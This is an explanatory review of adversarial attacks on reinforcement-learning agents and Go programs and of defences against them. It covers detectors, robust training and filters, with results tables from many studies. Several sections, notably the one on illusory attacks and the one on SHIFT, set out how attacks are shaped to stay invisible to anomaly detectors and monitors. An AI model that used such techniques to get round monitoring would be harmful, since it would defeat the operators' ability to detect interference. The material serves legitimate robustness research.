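In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

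Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In the second, a KataGo network and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each:

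| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
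| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks used variations on the ring. A person would find these variations about equally easy to counter, but the defences KataGo had learned against one did not reliably work against the next.

The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, the program beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the program searched more. But finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so few rounds were practical. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because an agent that plays only equally strong opponents may never explore the positions that a weaker but stranger opponent would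 create.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing transformer layers with conventional ones cut an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo's first repair did even better against an existing adversary but failed against a retrained one, so the new network also needs to be tested against a retrained adversary.

The 56% against the May 2024 version is the latest measured win rate against KataGo's main series. More recent evidence is anecdotal. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a champion who lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now defeat top programs by deliberately playing senseless, chaotic moves, even after giving them nine handicap stones.

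### Access, cost and visibility

An attacker who changes an agent's observations has to intercept the data between the sensor and the network, while an opponent only has to act in the same environment. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a pedestrian cannot add noise to a car's camera image but can walk in front of the car, and a trader cannot alter a rival's market data but can place orders that appear in it.

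Wang and colleagues use the same distinction to criticize a different attack on Go programs, which adds two moves to the position the program evaluates. They note that an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could simply make it resign.

| | Observation attack | Altered dynamics | Adversarial opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The data on its way to the victim | The physical surroundings, or the training environment | Another agent in the same task |
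| Usual limit | Size and number of perturbations | Size of the force, or change in probabilities | The rules of the task |
| Main cost | Computing perturbations, sometimes training | Acting on the environment | Training against the victim or a copy |
| What a person might see | Often nothing | A push, or actions with unusual results | Strange behaviour |

An opponent has no perturbation budget, since it can make any legal move, however much that changes what the victim sees. The main demand is the computation needed to prepare the attack, which varies enormously. The robot adversaries needed a few hours on an ordinary processor, while the second Go adversary needed about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Someone who copies a published method needs almost none of this computation.

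The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. A person cannot see a pixel change of a thousandth of the brightness range, but a second camera outside the attacker's control could reveal that the image is false. A robot writhing on the floor is obvious to anyone watching, and a second camera would show the same thing. A monitor would have to judge the robot's behaviour, because a check for falsified data would find nothing wrong.

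## Which attacks a detector notices

Majadas and colleagues built a detector that searches the victim's record of events for transitions that do not occur in normal operation. They tested it against the uniform, strategically timed, Q-value and multi-objective attacks. The detector needs no model of the environment and no examples of attacks.

### Clustering normal transitions

The detector treats each transition (state, action, next state and reward) as a single point. In cart-pole, a state has four numbers and the action and reward have one each, so a transition has ten. The developer prepares the detector before deployment:

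1. Run the trained victim without attacks and record its transitions.
2. Group the transitions with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points into the same cluster. The centre of a cluster is the average of its members.
3. Calculate the radius of each cluster, which is the mean distance of its members from the centre.

The detector finds the cluster centre nearest to each new transition. If the distance is greater than that cluster's radius, the detector reports an attack and the victim stops.

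Because the radius is the mean distance rather than the largest, some normal transitions usually lie outside it. If four normal transitions lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the centre, the radius is 2.5, and the detector would flag two of the transitions it was built from.

### A familiar state at the wrong moment

Majadas and colleagues use a 3-by-3 maze to show why the detector needs whole transitions. The victim reaches its goal in four steps, one of which takes it from the bottom row up to the middle row. From step 160 onwards, whenever the victim enters that middle-row cell, the attacker shows it the cell above instead.

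The cell above is an ordinary part of the maze, so a detector that checks each state separately finds nothing wrong. A detector that checks transitions finds a single upward move that covered two cells, which never happens in normal operation. In this example, each detector has one centre for every normal state or transition, so the distance stays at zero for the state detector and jumps for the transition detector.

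### How often the detector caught each attack

The full tests used a 10-by-10 grid world, cart-pole, mountain car and acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm upwards. Majadas and colleagues recorded about 25,000 normal transitions for each task and tried 64, 256 and 1,024 clusters. The threshold was 0.3 for the strategically timed attack and 1.4 for the Q-value attack. The multi-objective weights were 0.7 for high damage and 0.2 for low cost.

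The table gives the accuracy of detection with 1,024 clusters, which appears to mean the share of attacks that the detector caught:

| Task | Uniform | Strategically timed | Q-value | Multi-objective, high damage | Multi-objective, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mountain car | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
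| Acrobot | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every environment except acrobot, the detector caught the multi-objective attack at least as often as any other, even though that attack is designed to limit its own cost. It also pushed transitions furthest from their nearest centres, which Majadas and colleagues attribute to the attack leading the victim into unfamiliar states.

In the grid world, the distance between transitions and their cluster centres fell to zero with 512 or more clusters, so every distinct transition had its own cluster. The detector then flags any transition it has not seen before, so the 16% of uniform attacks that it missed were probably perturbations that happened to produce a normal transition.

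### False alarms change the ranking

If the table's figures count only the attacks caught, a detector that flagged every transition would score 1.00 throughout. To account for false alarms, Majadas and colleagues also gave all clusters the same radius, varied it, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate for each radius. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked transition lies further from its nearest centre than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

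By this measure the multi-objective attack was again generally the easiest to detect, followed by the Q-value attack, with an AUC above 0.8 in every task. In acrobot, the detector caught every strategically timed attack when it used the cluster radii, yet this attack had one of the lower AUCs. Distances in acrobot were already large without an attack, so a radius small enough to catch every attack probably also flags many clean transitions. The two tests set the radius differently, so they are not exactly comparable, but catching every attack in acrobot does not show that the detector is good.

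Some of the false alarms are debatable. Once the multi-objective attacker has led the victim somewhere unfamiliar, it stops perturbing, but the detector keeps flagging the victim's transitions. Majadas and colleagues count these alarms as false because nobody altered those observations. They therefore conclude that complex attacks are harder to detect, even though the multi-objective attack is the easiest to detect by their scores. An operator who wants to know whether someone has interfered with the agent would want these alarms.

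When an attack happens in an episode can also distort the scores. In acrobot, the detector had many clusters for the start of an episode and fewer for the end, so late transitions may lie further from a cluster centre even without an attack. That would make the Q-value attack, which tends to happen late in an episode, look easier to detect than it is.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) guard against this error by comparing each disturbed step with a clean step from the same point in an episode. In their tests, one detector had performed well mainly because its scores differed between early and late steps. Under the matched comparison, its average AUC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

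### Whether fewer strikes make an attack stealthier

In mountain car, the detector caught 61% of uniform attacks and 63% of strategically timed ones, so the detection table gives no evidence that striking rarely makes each strike harder to catch. Fewer strikes do improve an attacker's chance of escaping detection over a whole episode. If the detector catches each strike independently with probability 0.63, an attacker has a 37% chance of escaping detection with one strike, 0.7% with five, and practically none when striking at every step.

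The table doesn't separate the effect of timing on detection from the effect of the choice of perturbation, because only the multi-objective attacker chose its perturbations. That attacker may also have been detected more often because of the states it led the victim into.

An earlier study by the same research group, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues), gives better evidence about timing. It generated the noise in the same way for every attack on a given task, and compared a uniform attack that struck on half the steps with a value-triggered attack and a strategically timed one.

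The table shows results for DBSCAN, which here counts the normal transitions within a fixed distance of a new one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of attacked transitions the detector catches and the share of clean transitions it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and attack | Return | Total noise per episode | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, none | 200.0 | 0 | – |
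| Cart-pole, uniform | 116.7 | 43.5 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole, value-triggered | 50.8 | 20.4 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole, strategically timed | 52.8 | 22.3 | 1.00 |
| Mountain car, none | −99.0 | 0 | – |
| Mountain car, uniform | −149.9 | 13.4 | 1.00 |
| Mountain car, value-triggered | −188.7 | 9.3 | 1.00 |
| Mountain car, strategically timed | −154.4 | 5.7 | 1.00 |

In cart-pole, the two selective attacks did more damage than the uniform attack with about half the noise, but DBSCAN detected all three equally well. A value trigger does not always reduce noise. In a task where a taxi delivers a passenger, it injected more than five times as much noise as the uniform attack, because the victim stayed near its goal and kept triggering the attack.

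These accuracies are inflated for two reasons. The researchers restored the true state after each detection, so the victim had little chance to reach unfamiliar states. They also used whichever of two feature-scaling methods worked better in each task. With the worse method, DBSCAN's accuracy in cart-pole fell to between 0.50 and 0.67. The distance formula that Majadas and colleagues give does not rescale the features, so features with a wide range can dominate it.

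Detecting an attack does not necessarily undo its effects. In a second test, Villanueva and colleagues replaced each flagged observation with an estimate based on similar recorded transitions. This restored almost none of the return lost to the value-triggered attack in cart-pole, because the attack altered many observations in a row and the errors in the estimates built up until the detector began to fail.

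### Detectors that check one observation

Majadas and colleagues argue that detectors based on single observations are ineffective in reinforcement learning. That holds for their maze, but such a detector can work when perturbations produce observations unlike any normal one. *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, tested this on a simulated motorway, where the attacker used PGD to make a PPO agent brake, speed up or keep changing lanes.

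The detectors compare the outputs of the policy network's hidden layers for the current observation with those from normal driving. Of the 11 detection methods tested, eight had an AUC of 1.00 against all three attacks at an l2 budget of 3.0. The lowest AUC of any method was 0.90.

In a further test, the detector stopped the car whenever it raised an alarm, which prevented most of the crashes. But the researchers had set its false positive rate at 10%. An episode lasts up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent, the detector would stop an unattacked car in about 98.5% of full-length episodes. A car that almost always stops early will seldom crash, however well its detector recognizes attacks. Because the AUC was so high, a stricter threshold might have worked nearly as well.

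On Atari images, single-observation detectors caught trained attacks less often than simple attacks. He and colleagues tested 1,000 attacked images from each attack with a detector called EPS-AD, which measures how far an image differs statistically from natural ones. In Pong, it caught 83% of FGSM images and 69% of strategically timed ones, but 52% from PA-AD and 45% from their own AAT. They do not report its false-alarm rate.

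This is the reverse of the ranking in Majadas and colleagues' tests, where the trained attacker was the easiest to detect. The two detectors use different evidence. A perturbation that is nearly invisible in each image can still lead the victim along a route it never normally takes.

### Illusory attacks

A perturbation can also be large and still leave a perfectly normal record. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that limit how much an observer could learn from the victim's whole sequence of observations and actions. Let P(τ) be the probability of a sequence τ without an attack and P′(τ) its probability under attack. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

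KL = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ) / P′(τ)]

The attacker minimizes the victim's return while keeping this divergence at or below a limit. The paper calls the limit ε, which elsewhere means the perturbation budget. If the divergence is zero, each sequence is equally likely with or without the attack, so no test on the sequences can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

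The paper's example has a single step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. Suppose the right action earns 2 in A and 0.5 in B, and a wrong one earns nothing, which fits the reported returns. A victim that always chooses correctly then earns 1 on average.

An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then observes A in 2/3 of episodes instead of the usual 1/3, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. A perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim still observes A in 1/3 of episodes and B in 2/3. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker doesn't change the observation, so avoiding detection leaves the victim an average return of 1/3 × 0.5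 = 1/6 instead of 0.

In longer tasks, the attacker can give the victim a simulated episode:

1. The attacker reads the true starting state and shows the victim its mirror image. This is just as likely as the true state, because starting states in these tasks are symmetrical around a central point.
2. The victim chooses an action, which takes effect in the real environment.
3. The attacker applies the same action to the false state in a simulator and shows the victim the result.
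4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.

The victim balances a simulated pole while the real one falls. Every transition it records follows the environment's dynamics, so the clustering detector should flag these transitions no more often than clean ones. The same applies to detectors that monitor the victim's behaviour, such as AD3, which Wu and colleagues describe as modelling the statistics of an agent's action sequences.

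A perfect attack needs an exact simulator and complete control over the observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also trained attackers that work within a perturbation budget. Training penalizes the attacker when an observation differs from the one that should follow the previous observation and action. The penalty grows when this divergence exceeds the allowed limit and shrinks when it stays below.

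### What the illusion costs the attacker

The researchers tested these attacks against PEDM, a detector that uses several neural networks to predict the next state and measures the error. They added up the errors over time and set the threshold so that about 3% of clean episodes triggered an alarm. They compared the attacks with SA-RL, which does not account for detection.

SA-RL and the trained illusory attack had an l2 budget of 0.2 on scaled observations, while the perfect attack had no effective limit. Each cell gives the victim's return, with the share of episodes that triggered an alarm in brackets:

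| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Trained illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Cart-pole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

In cart-pole, stealth barely reduced the attack's effectiveness. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the agent's return by only 29%, perhaps because a policy that hops forward in the simulation also hops reasonably well in reality.

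Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the trained attackers' allowed divergence to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which gave the attackers an advantage. A detector that the attackers had not been tuned against might do better. In HalfCheetah, the detector raised an alarm in 0% of attacked episodes but 3.1% of clean ones, so the attacked observations may have been more predictable than real ones. A detector that also flagged unusually small prediction errors might catch this attack.

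The researchers also asked ten graduate students to watch short clips of the pendulum and cart-pole and judge whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The students rejected 34.2% of clean clips, 32.4% of clips with trained illusory attacks and 81.4% of clips with SA-RL attacks. Illusory attacks were therefore much harder to spot than SA-RL attacks, though with so few people, and cart-pole clips of only ten frames, the study could have missed a modest difference between clean and illusory clips.

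An illusory attack fails if the victim has evidence outside the attacker's control, such as readings from a second sensor. The reward could also expose the attack to a detector like that of Majadas and colleagues, which clusters transitions that include the reward. For example, a pendulum that appears upright cannot earn the reward for hanging down. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the victim works out any reward from its own observations, which an attacker can falsify.

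### Consistent illusions in camera images

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that illusory attacks do not scale to images. Their method, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image model, to generate false frames that follow plausibly from earlier ones. It uses the victim's Q-values to steer the model towards frames that lead to bad actions.

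One version of the SHIFT attack, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and changes a detail, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, starts from the false history the victim has already seen, so it can make a car appear to have passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching. In the Atari game Freeway, attacking an undefended DQN agent on every step reduced its score from 34.1 to 1.2 with SHIFT-O and to 12.2 with SHIFT-I.

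A detector that compares frames could notice SHIFT-O, because a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes does not fit the previous frames. The images in SHIFT-I's false journey are consistent with each other, but a single true image would expose them as false. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe a conflict between changing what an image means, matching the images before it and staying close to the real scene. No attack they compared did best on all three.

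The evidence that SHIFT's frames look realistic is weaker than it seems. Realism was measured by the error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal images and does badly on abnormal ones. In Freeway, the error was about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT and 3.45 for a faint PGD perturbation. But SHIFT also uses an autoencoder to correct its frames while generating them, so the comparison favours it.

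### Newer detectors and genuine but late observations

Image detectors can also use predictions. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) presents a detector for agents such as DreamerV3, which learn to predict how their environment will develop. The detector compares the predicted images with the ones the agent receives. When a force pushed a simulated lunar lander sideways, the two clearly differed, but they gradually converged over the next few steps as the agent took in new images. A detector relying on this difference would therefore have to raise the alarm quickly. The test used a physical push, whereas an illusory attack would be designed to keep the images consistent with the predictions throughout.

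Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors, including PEDM, on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander. PEDM had the highest average AUC, at 0.874. The results varied far more between faults than this average suggests:

| Fault | Best AUC of any detector |
|---|---|
| Random noise on every sensor | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings that drop to zero | 0.998 |
| Actuator that sticks on one action | 0.919 |
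| Observations that arrive up to ten steps late | 0.697 |
| Changed dynamics, but only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Noise was easy to detect because it produces readings that never occur in normal flight. The best detector did only moderately well on delayed observations, which are genuine readings in the correct order but mistimed relative to the lander's actions. These faults were accidental, and no attacker was adjusting them to avoid detection.

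## Attacks on agents trained to resist them

A developer can train an agent to perform well despite attacks instead of trying to detect them. This training reduces the damage considerably, but strong attackers still cause large losses, and some agents trained this way earn much less reward than ordinary agents when nobody attacks.

### Training on perturbed observations

The simplest method, adversarial training, exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. At each step, the developer perturbs the observation with an attack such as FGSM. The agent acts on the perturbed observation and updates its policy or Q-values from the resulting reward.

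What the agent learns from this training depends largely on which state it uses in the update. If it uses the perturbed observation, it can learn that what looks like the hall is sometimes the landing. If it uses the true state, which a simulator can supply, it gets accurate Q-values but does not learn that its observations may be wrong.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested the second version. In their method, PB-GT, the agent gathers experience under attack but updates its Q-values from true states. After training, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Under attack, PB-GT did about as badly as ordinary Q-learning. Even perfect Q-values don't protect an agent if the attacker can make it look up the values of the wrong state.

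### Penalizing actions that change within the budget

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed the robust Sarsa attack, proposed a defence in the same 2020 paper. They add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + κ Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

B(s) is again the set of permitted observations, D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update works as follows:

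1. Take a batch of states that the agent has visited.
2. For each state, search within the budget for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most.
3. Add the size of that change to the loss.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the total.

For a DQN agent, the penalty uses Q-values instead. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2.0 and 1.9, and a permitted perturbation changes them to 1.8 and 2.1. The agent would switch to the second action, so the penalty is the difference between the new values, 0.3. Training reduces this difference until the original action's Q-value remains higher by a small fixed margin.

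The deployed agent needs no extra computation. However, the penalty does not depend on how much a change of action loses. It counts a switch in the hall, which loses 1, as heavily as the same switch on the landing, which loses 20. It can also conflict with good performance where neighbouring states need different actions. For example, a car that should start braking 30 metres before a stop line has to change its action at that point.

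### Training the victim and attacker in turns

The researchers who introduced the SA-RL attacker in 2021 also used it to train victims. Their method, ATLA, alternates between two stages:

1. The victim trains while a fixed attacker perturbs its observations.
2. The attacker trains against the now fixed victim, as in SA-RL.

Pinto and colleagues had used the same alternating training with an adversary that pushed the robot. Venkatesh and colleagues note that training two agents takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

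In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared ATLA agents under several attacks. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes. For comparison, the third column shows the ordinary PPO agents that Sun, Zheng and colleagues attacked with the same budgets.

| Task | ε | Ordinary agent, PA-AD | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, robust Sarsa | ATLA, SA-RL | ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
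| Hopper | 0.075 | 160 | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 804 | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −356 | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −2,580 | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

ATLA helped in all four tasks, but PA-AD still reduced the agents' normal return by between 58% and 96%. The Walker2d agent lost only 5% under SA-RL, the type of attacker it had trained with, but 68% under PA-AD. Training against PA-AD instead, a variant called PA-ATLA, raises the Ant agent's return under PA-AD from 220 to 2,986.

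### Why a weak test can make a defence look strong

FGSM computes one perturbation per observation, although the budget allows many others. An agent trained on FGSM perturbations may resist those but remain vulnerable to the rest. FGSM also does not account for how much harm the new action does. A trained attacker learns from the return the victim loses and can find weaknesses that FGSM misses.

The experiments of Venkatesh and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. They used ten-step PGD instead of FGSM. In their task, an agent crosses a square of 5 by 5 units to reach gold while avoiding bombs, and each move costs 1. The attacker can shift each coordinate of the observed position by up to 0.25. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs:

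| Agent | No attack | Random noise | PGD | Search over 32 perturbations | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.08 | 4.34 | 4.06 | −20.75 | −18.12 |
| PB-GT | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.06 | −16.12 | −14.06 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 3.67 | 4.37 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 1.34 |

All three agents, including the one with no defence, are equally robust to PGD, but only pessimistic Q-learning gives real protection against the trained attacker.

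PGD changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the visited states, although a change was possible within the budget in at least 47%. These changes can't have mattered much, since the return barely changed. The search attack also needs no training, but it checks each candidate against the Q-values in the true state, as Pattanaik and colleagues' random sampling does. This check was enough for it to do about as much damage as the trained attacker.

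### Choosing an action for the worst possible state

Pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, takes into account that the observation may be false. The agent keeps a list of the states it could be in:

1. At the start of an episode, every state is on the list.
2. After each observation, the agent removes the states from which the attacker could not have produced it within the budget.
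3. For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value among the remaining states. It takes the action for which this lowest value is highest.
4. The agent works out where that action would lead from each remaining state, and these results become the new list.

Suppose a robot at a fork could be in state A or B. Going left is worth 10 in A and −10 in B, going right is worth −10 in A and 10 in B, and waiting is worth 4 in both. An ordinary agent that observes A goes left and loses heavily if the true state is B, while the pessimistic agent waits.

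The original method uses this worst-case reasoning both to learn Q-values and to choose actions after training. Venkatesh and colleagues tested these uses separately by pairing each set of Q-values with each way of choosing actions. In five runs of the task above, an agent with PB-GT's Q-values earned −17.63 against the trained attacker when it chose actions by the ordinary rule and 2.26 when it used the worst-case rule. Most of the protection therefore comes from how the deployed agent chooses actions, so a developer cannot avoid the worst-case computation at deployment by using it only in training.

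A pessimistic agent can perform very poorly when nobody attacks. In a version of the task with 25 cells, the attacker could shift the observed position by one cell. The pessimistic agent's return without attacks was −687, against about 7 for ordinary Q-learning. It could usually narrow its true position only to three or four cells, some of them next to the bomb, and 70% of its unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit without reaching the gold or the bomb.

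On cart-pole, with ε = 0.05, both agents scored 500 without an attack, so the rule did not reduce return. Under a trained attacker, the pessimistic agent averaged 420 and the ordinary one 300, but this difference is uncertain because there were five runs and the standard deviations were about 180. Each decision also took about 34 times as long with the rule. In both continuous tasks, the agent needed an exact model of the dynamics to update its list.

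An attacker can also exploit knowledge of the defence. In the 25-cell task, the pessimistic agent's mean return was −435 against attackers that could read its list of possible states and −159 against attackers that could not. Both returns were higher than its return without an attack, probably because the attacks left fewer possible states, which made the agent less cautious.

### What hardening costs when nobody attacks

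*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. It tests each agent under six attacks, including robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, with the same budgets as in the ATLA table. "Worst attack" is the lowest of the six mean returns. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often attacks must occur before the agent trained against the attacker has a higher average return.

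| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, worst attack | Share of episodes attacked at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 44% |

If attacks are rare, these hardened agents are a poor choice when judged by average return. An operator might still prefer them where a single failure would be catastrophic.

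Li, Lv and colleagues argue that the conflict is not fundamental. If no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, the best policy without an attacker is also the best against the strongest attacker. They blame the training process, because gradient methods can stop at a policy that no small adjustment improves, and a very strong attacker creates many such policies with low returns. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training to avoid these policies, and it consistently did better than plain worst-case training.

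ATLA's results support the view that such large losses are avoidable. The ATLA agents' normal returns ranged from 14% lower to 4% higher than those of Sun, Zheng and colleagues' ordinary agents. But the theoretical argument does not cover every task. In the 25-cell grid, a one-cell shift can make two cells that need different moves look the same, so some loss may be unavoidable there regardless of training.

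### PROTECTED, which switches between several policies

Liu, Deng and colleagues object that worst-case training prepares an agent for an attacker it may never face. A real attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors, so its attacks may be infrequent or weak. Their method, PROTECTED, trains several policies and learns after deployment which one suits the current conditions.

During training, the developer adds one policy at a time. The developer trains each new policy together with an attacker to find the policy and attack that give the new policy the largest lead over the best existing one. The attacker therefore searches for situations that the existing policies handle badly, which may involve weak attacks as well as strong ones.

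After deployment, the agent chooses between the policies as follows:

1. All policies start with equal probability.
2. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy at random and uses it until the episode ends.
3. The agent divides the return by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's running score.
4. Policies with higher scores become more likely in the next episode.

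The division in step 3 compensates for how rarely the agent uses some policies. A return of 3,000 from a policy with a probability of 0.2 counts as 15,000, because the agent would use that policy in only one episode in five.

The table compares PROTECTED, with five policies, with two methods that train a single policy. WocaR estimates the policy's worst-case value directly instead of training a separate attacker. Each cell gives the mean return without an attack, then under PA-AD:

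| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 / 2,521 | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

PROTECTED had the highest mean in every cell. Its lead under PA-AD on Hopper and HalfCheetah was well within the variation between episodes, but its lead on Walker2d was large. An appendix gives 4,239 instead of 5,803 for the same result, but the appendix figure is also listed as WocaR's best run, so it is probably a copying error.

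In a further test on Ant, PA-AD switched on and off between episodes. PROTECTED earned more on average than the other two methods, whether the switches were regular or random. This supports its use against occasional attacks if each attack lasts for many episodes. The agent took up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy and cannot change policy during an episode, so an attack limited to one episode would end before the agent adapted.

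Unlike an ordinary trained policy, PROTECTED also needs to observe its true return after deployment. An attacker who could falsify those returns could steer the agent towards the wrong policy. Training takes about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR, and in some tasks the number of policies needed doubles with every extra step in the episode. On the four robots, however, three policies were enough to beat the single-policy methods under PA-AD.

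### Filtering observations instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and process each observation before the agent receives it. The RoAd-RL benchmark of Mohan and colleagues tests only defences of this kind and leaves adversarial training to future work. It tests six agents against FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential features.

The table gives some results for budgets up to 0.05, on the same scale as before, where 1 means no loss. Smoothing averages the last three observations, and rounding stores each feature in 4 bits. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

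| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Rounding | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Motorway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| Motorway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

Mohan and colleagues describe smoothing as consistently strong, but it nearly halved the score of the motorway SAC agent, which the attack alone had not harmed. In all four rows, agents scored lower with the detector than under the attack alone. A filter can therefore harm an agent more than the attack does, so developers should first test it without an attack.

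### Agents that plan with a learned model

Two 2026 evaluations cover agents that learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will develop. Neither includes agents trained to resist attacks, so the results show how vulnerable current designs are without such training.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks. They used FGSM and PGD with five aims, such as lowering the agent's value estimate or disturbing its internal state. Lowering the value estimate was the most damaging in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. These agents do not use the value estimate to choose actions after training, so the attack probably works by distorting the internal state on which both the estimate and the action depend.

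The experiments also varied which frames the attacker changed. The table shows results for R2-Dreamer, on average the most robust of the four agents, on four tasks with l-infinity budgets up to 0.12. A score of 1 would mean that the agent got the maximum task score at every budget.

| Frames attacked | Lowering the value estimate | Average of the five aims | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.442 | 0.515 | 0.912 |
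| First half of the episode | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.935 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.737 | 0.782 | 0.936 |
| Every second frame | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.922 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.890 | 0.934 | 0.954 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.962 |

Early attacks did more harm than late ones, partly because their effects had more time to accumulate. Attacking every fourth frame did little more damage than random noise. But attacks at fixed intervals take no account of which moments matter, so this result is not good evidence that the agents can withstand a 25% attack rate. At about that rate, Lin and colleagues' timed attack did as much damage as the uniform attack in Atari games.

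Zhang, Tan and colleagues also tested filters such as JPEG compression. The filters restored part of the lost performance, but less of it when the attacker accounted for the filter when computing the perturbation. RoAd-RL's attacks do not adapt to the filters, so its scores may overstate how well the filters work.

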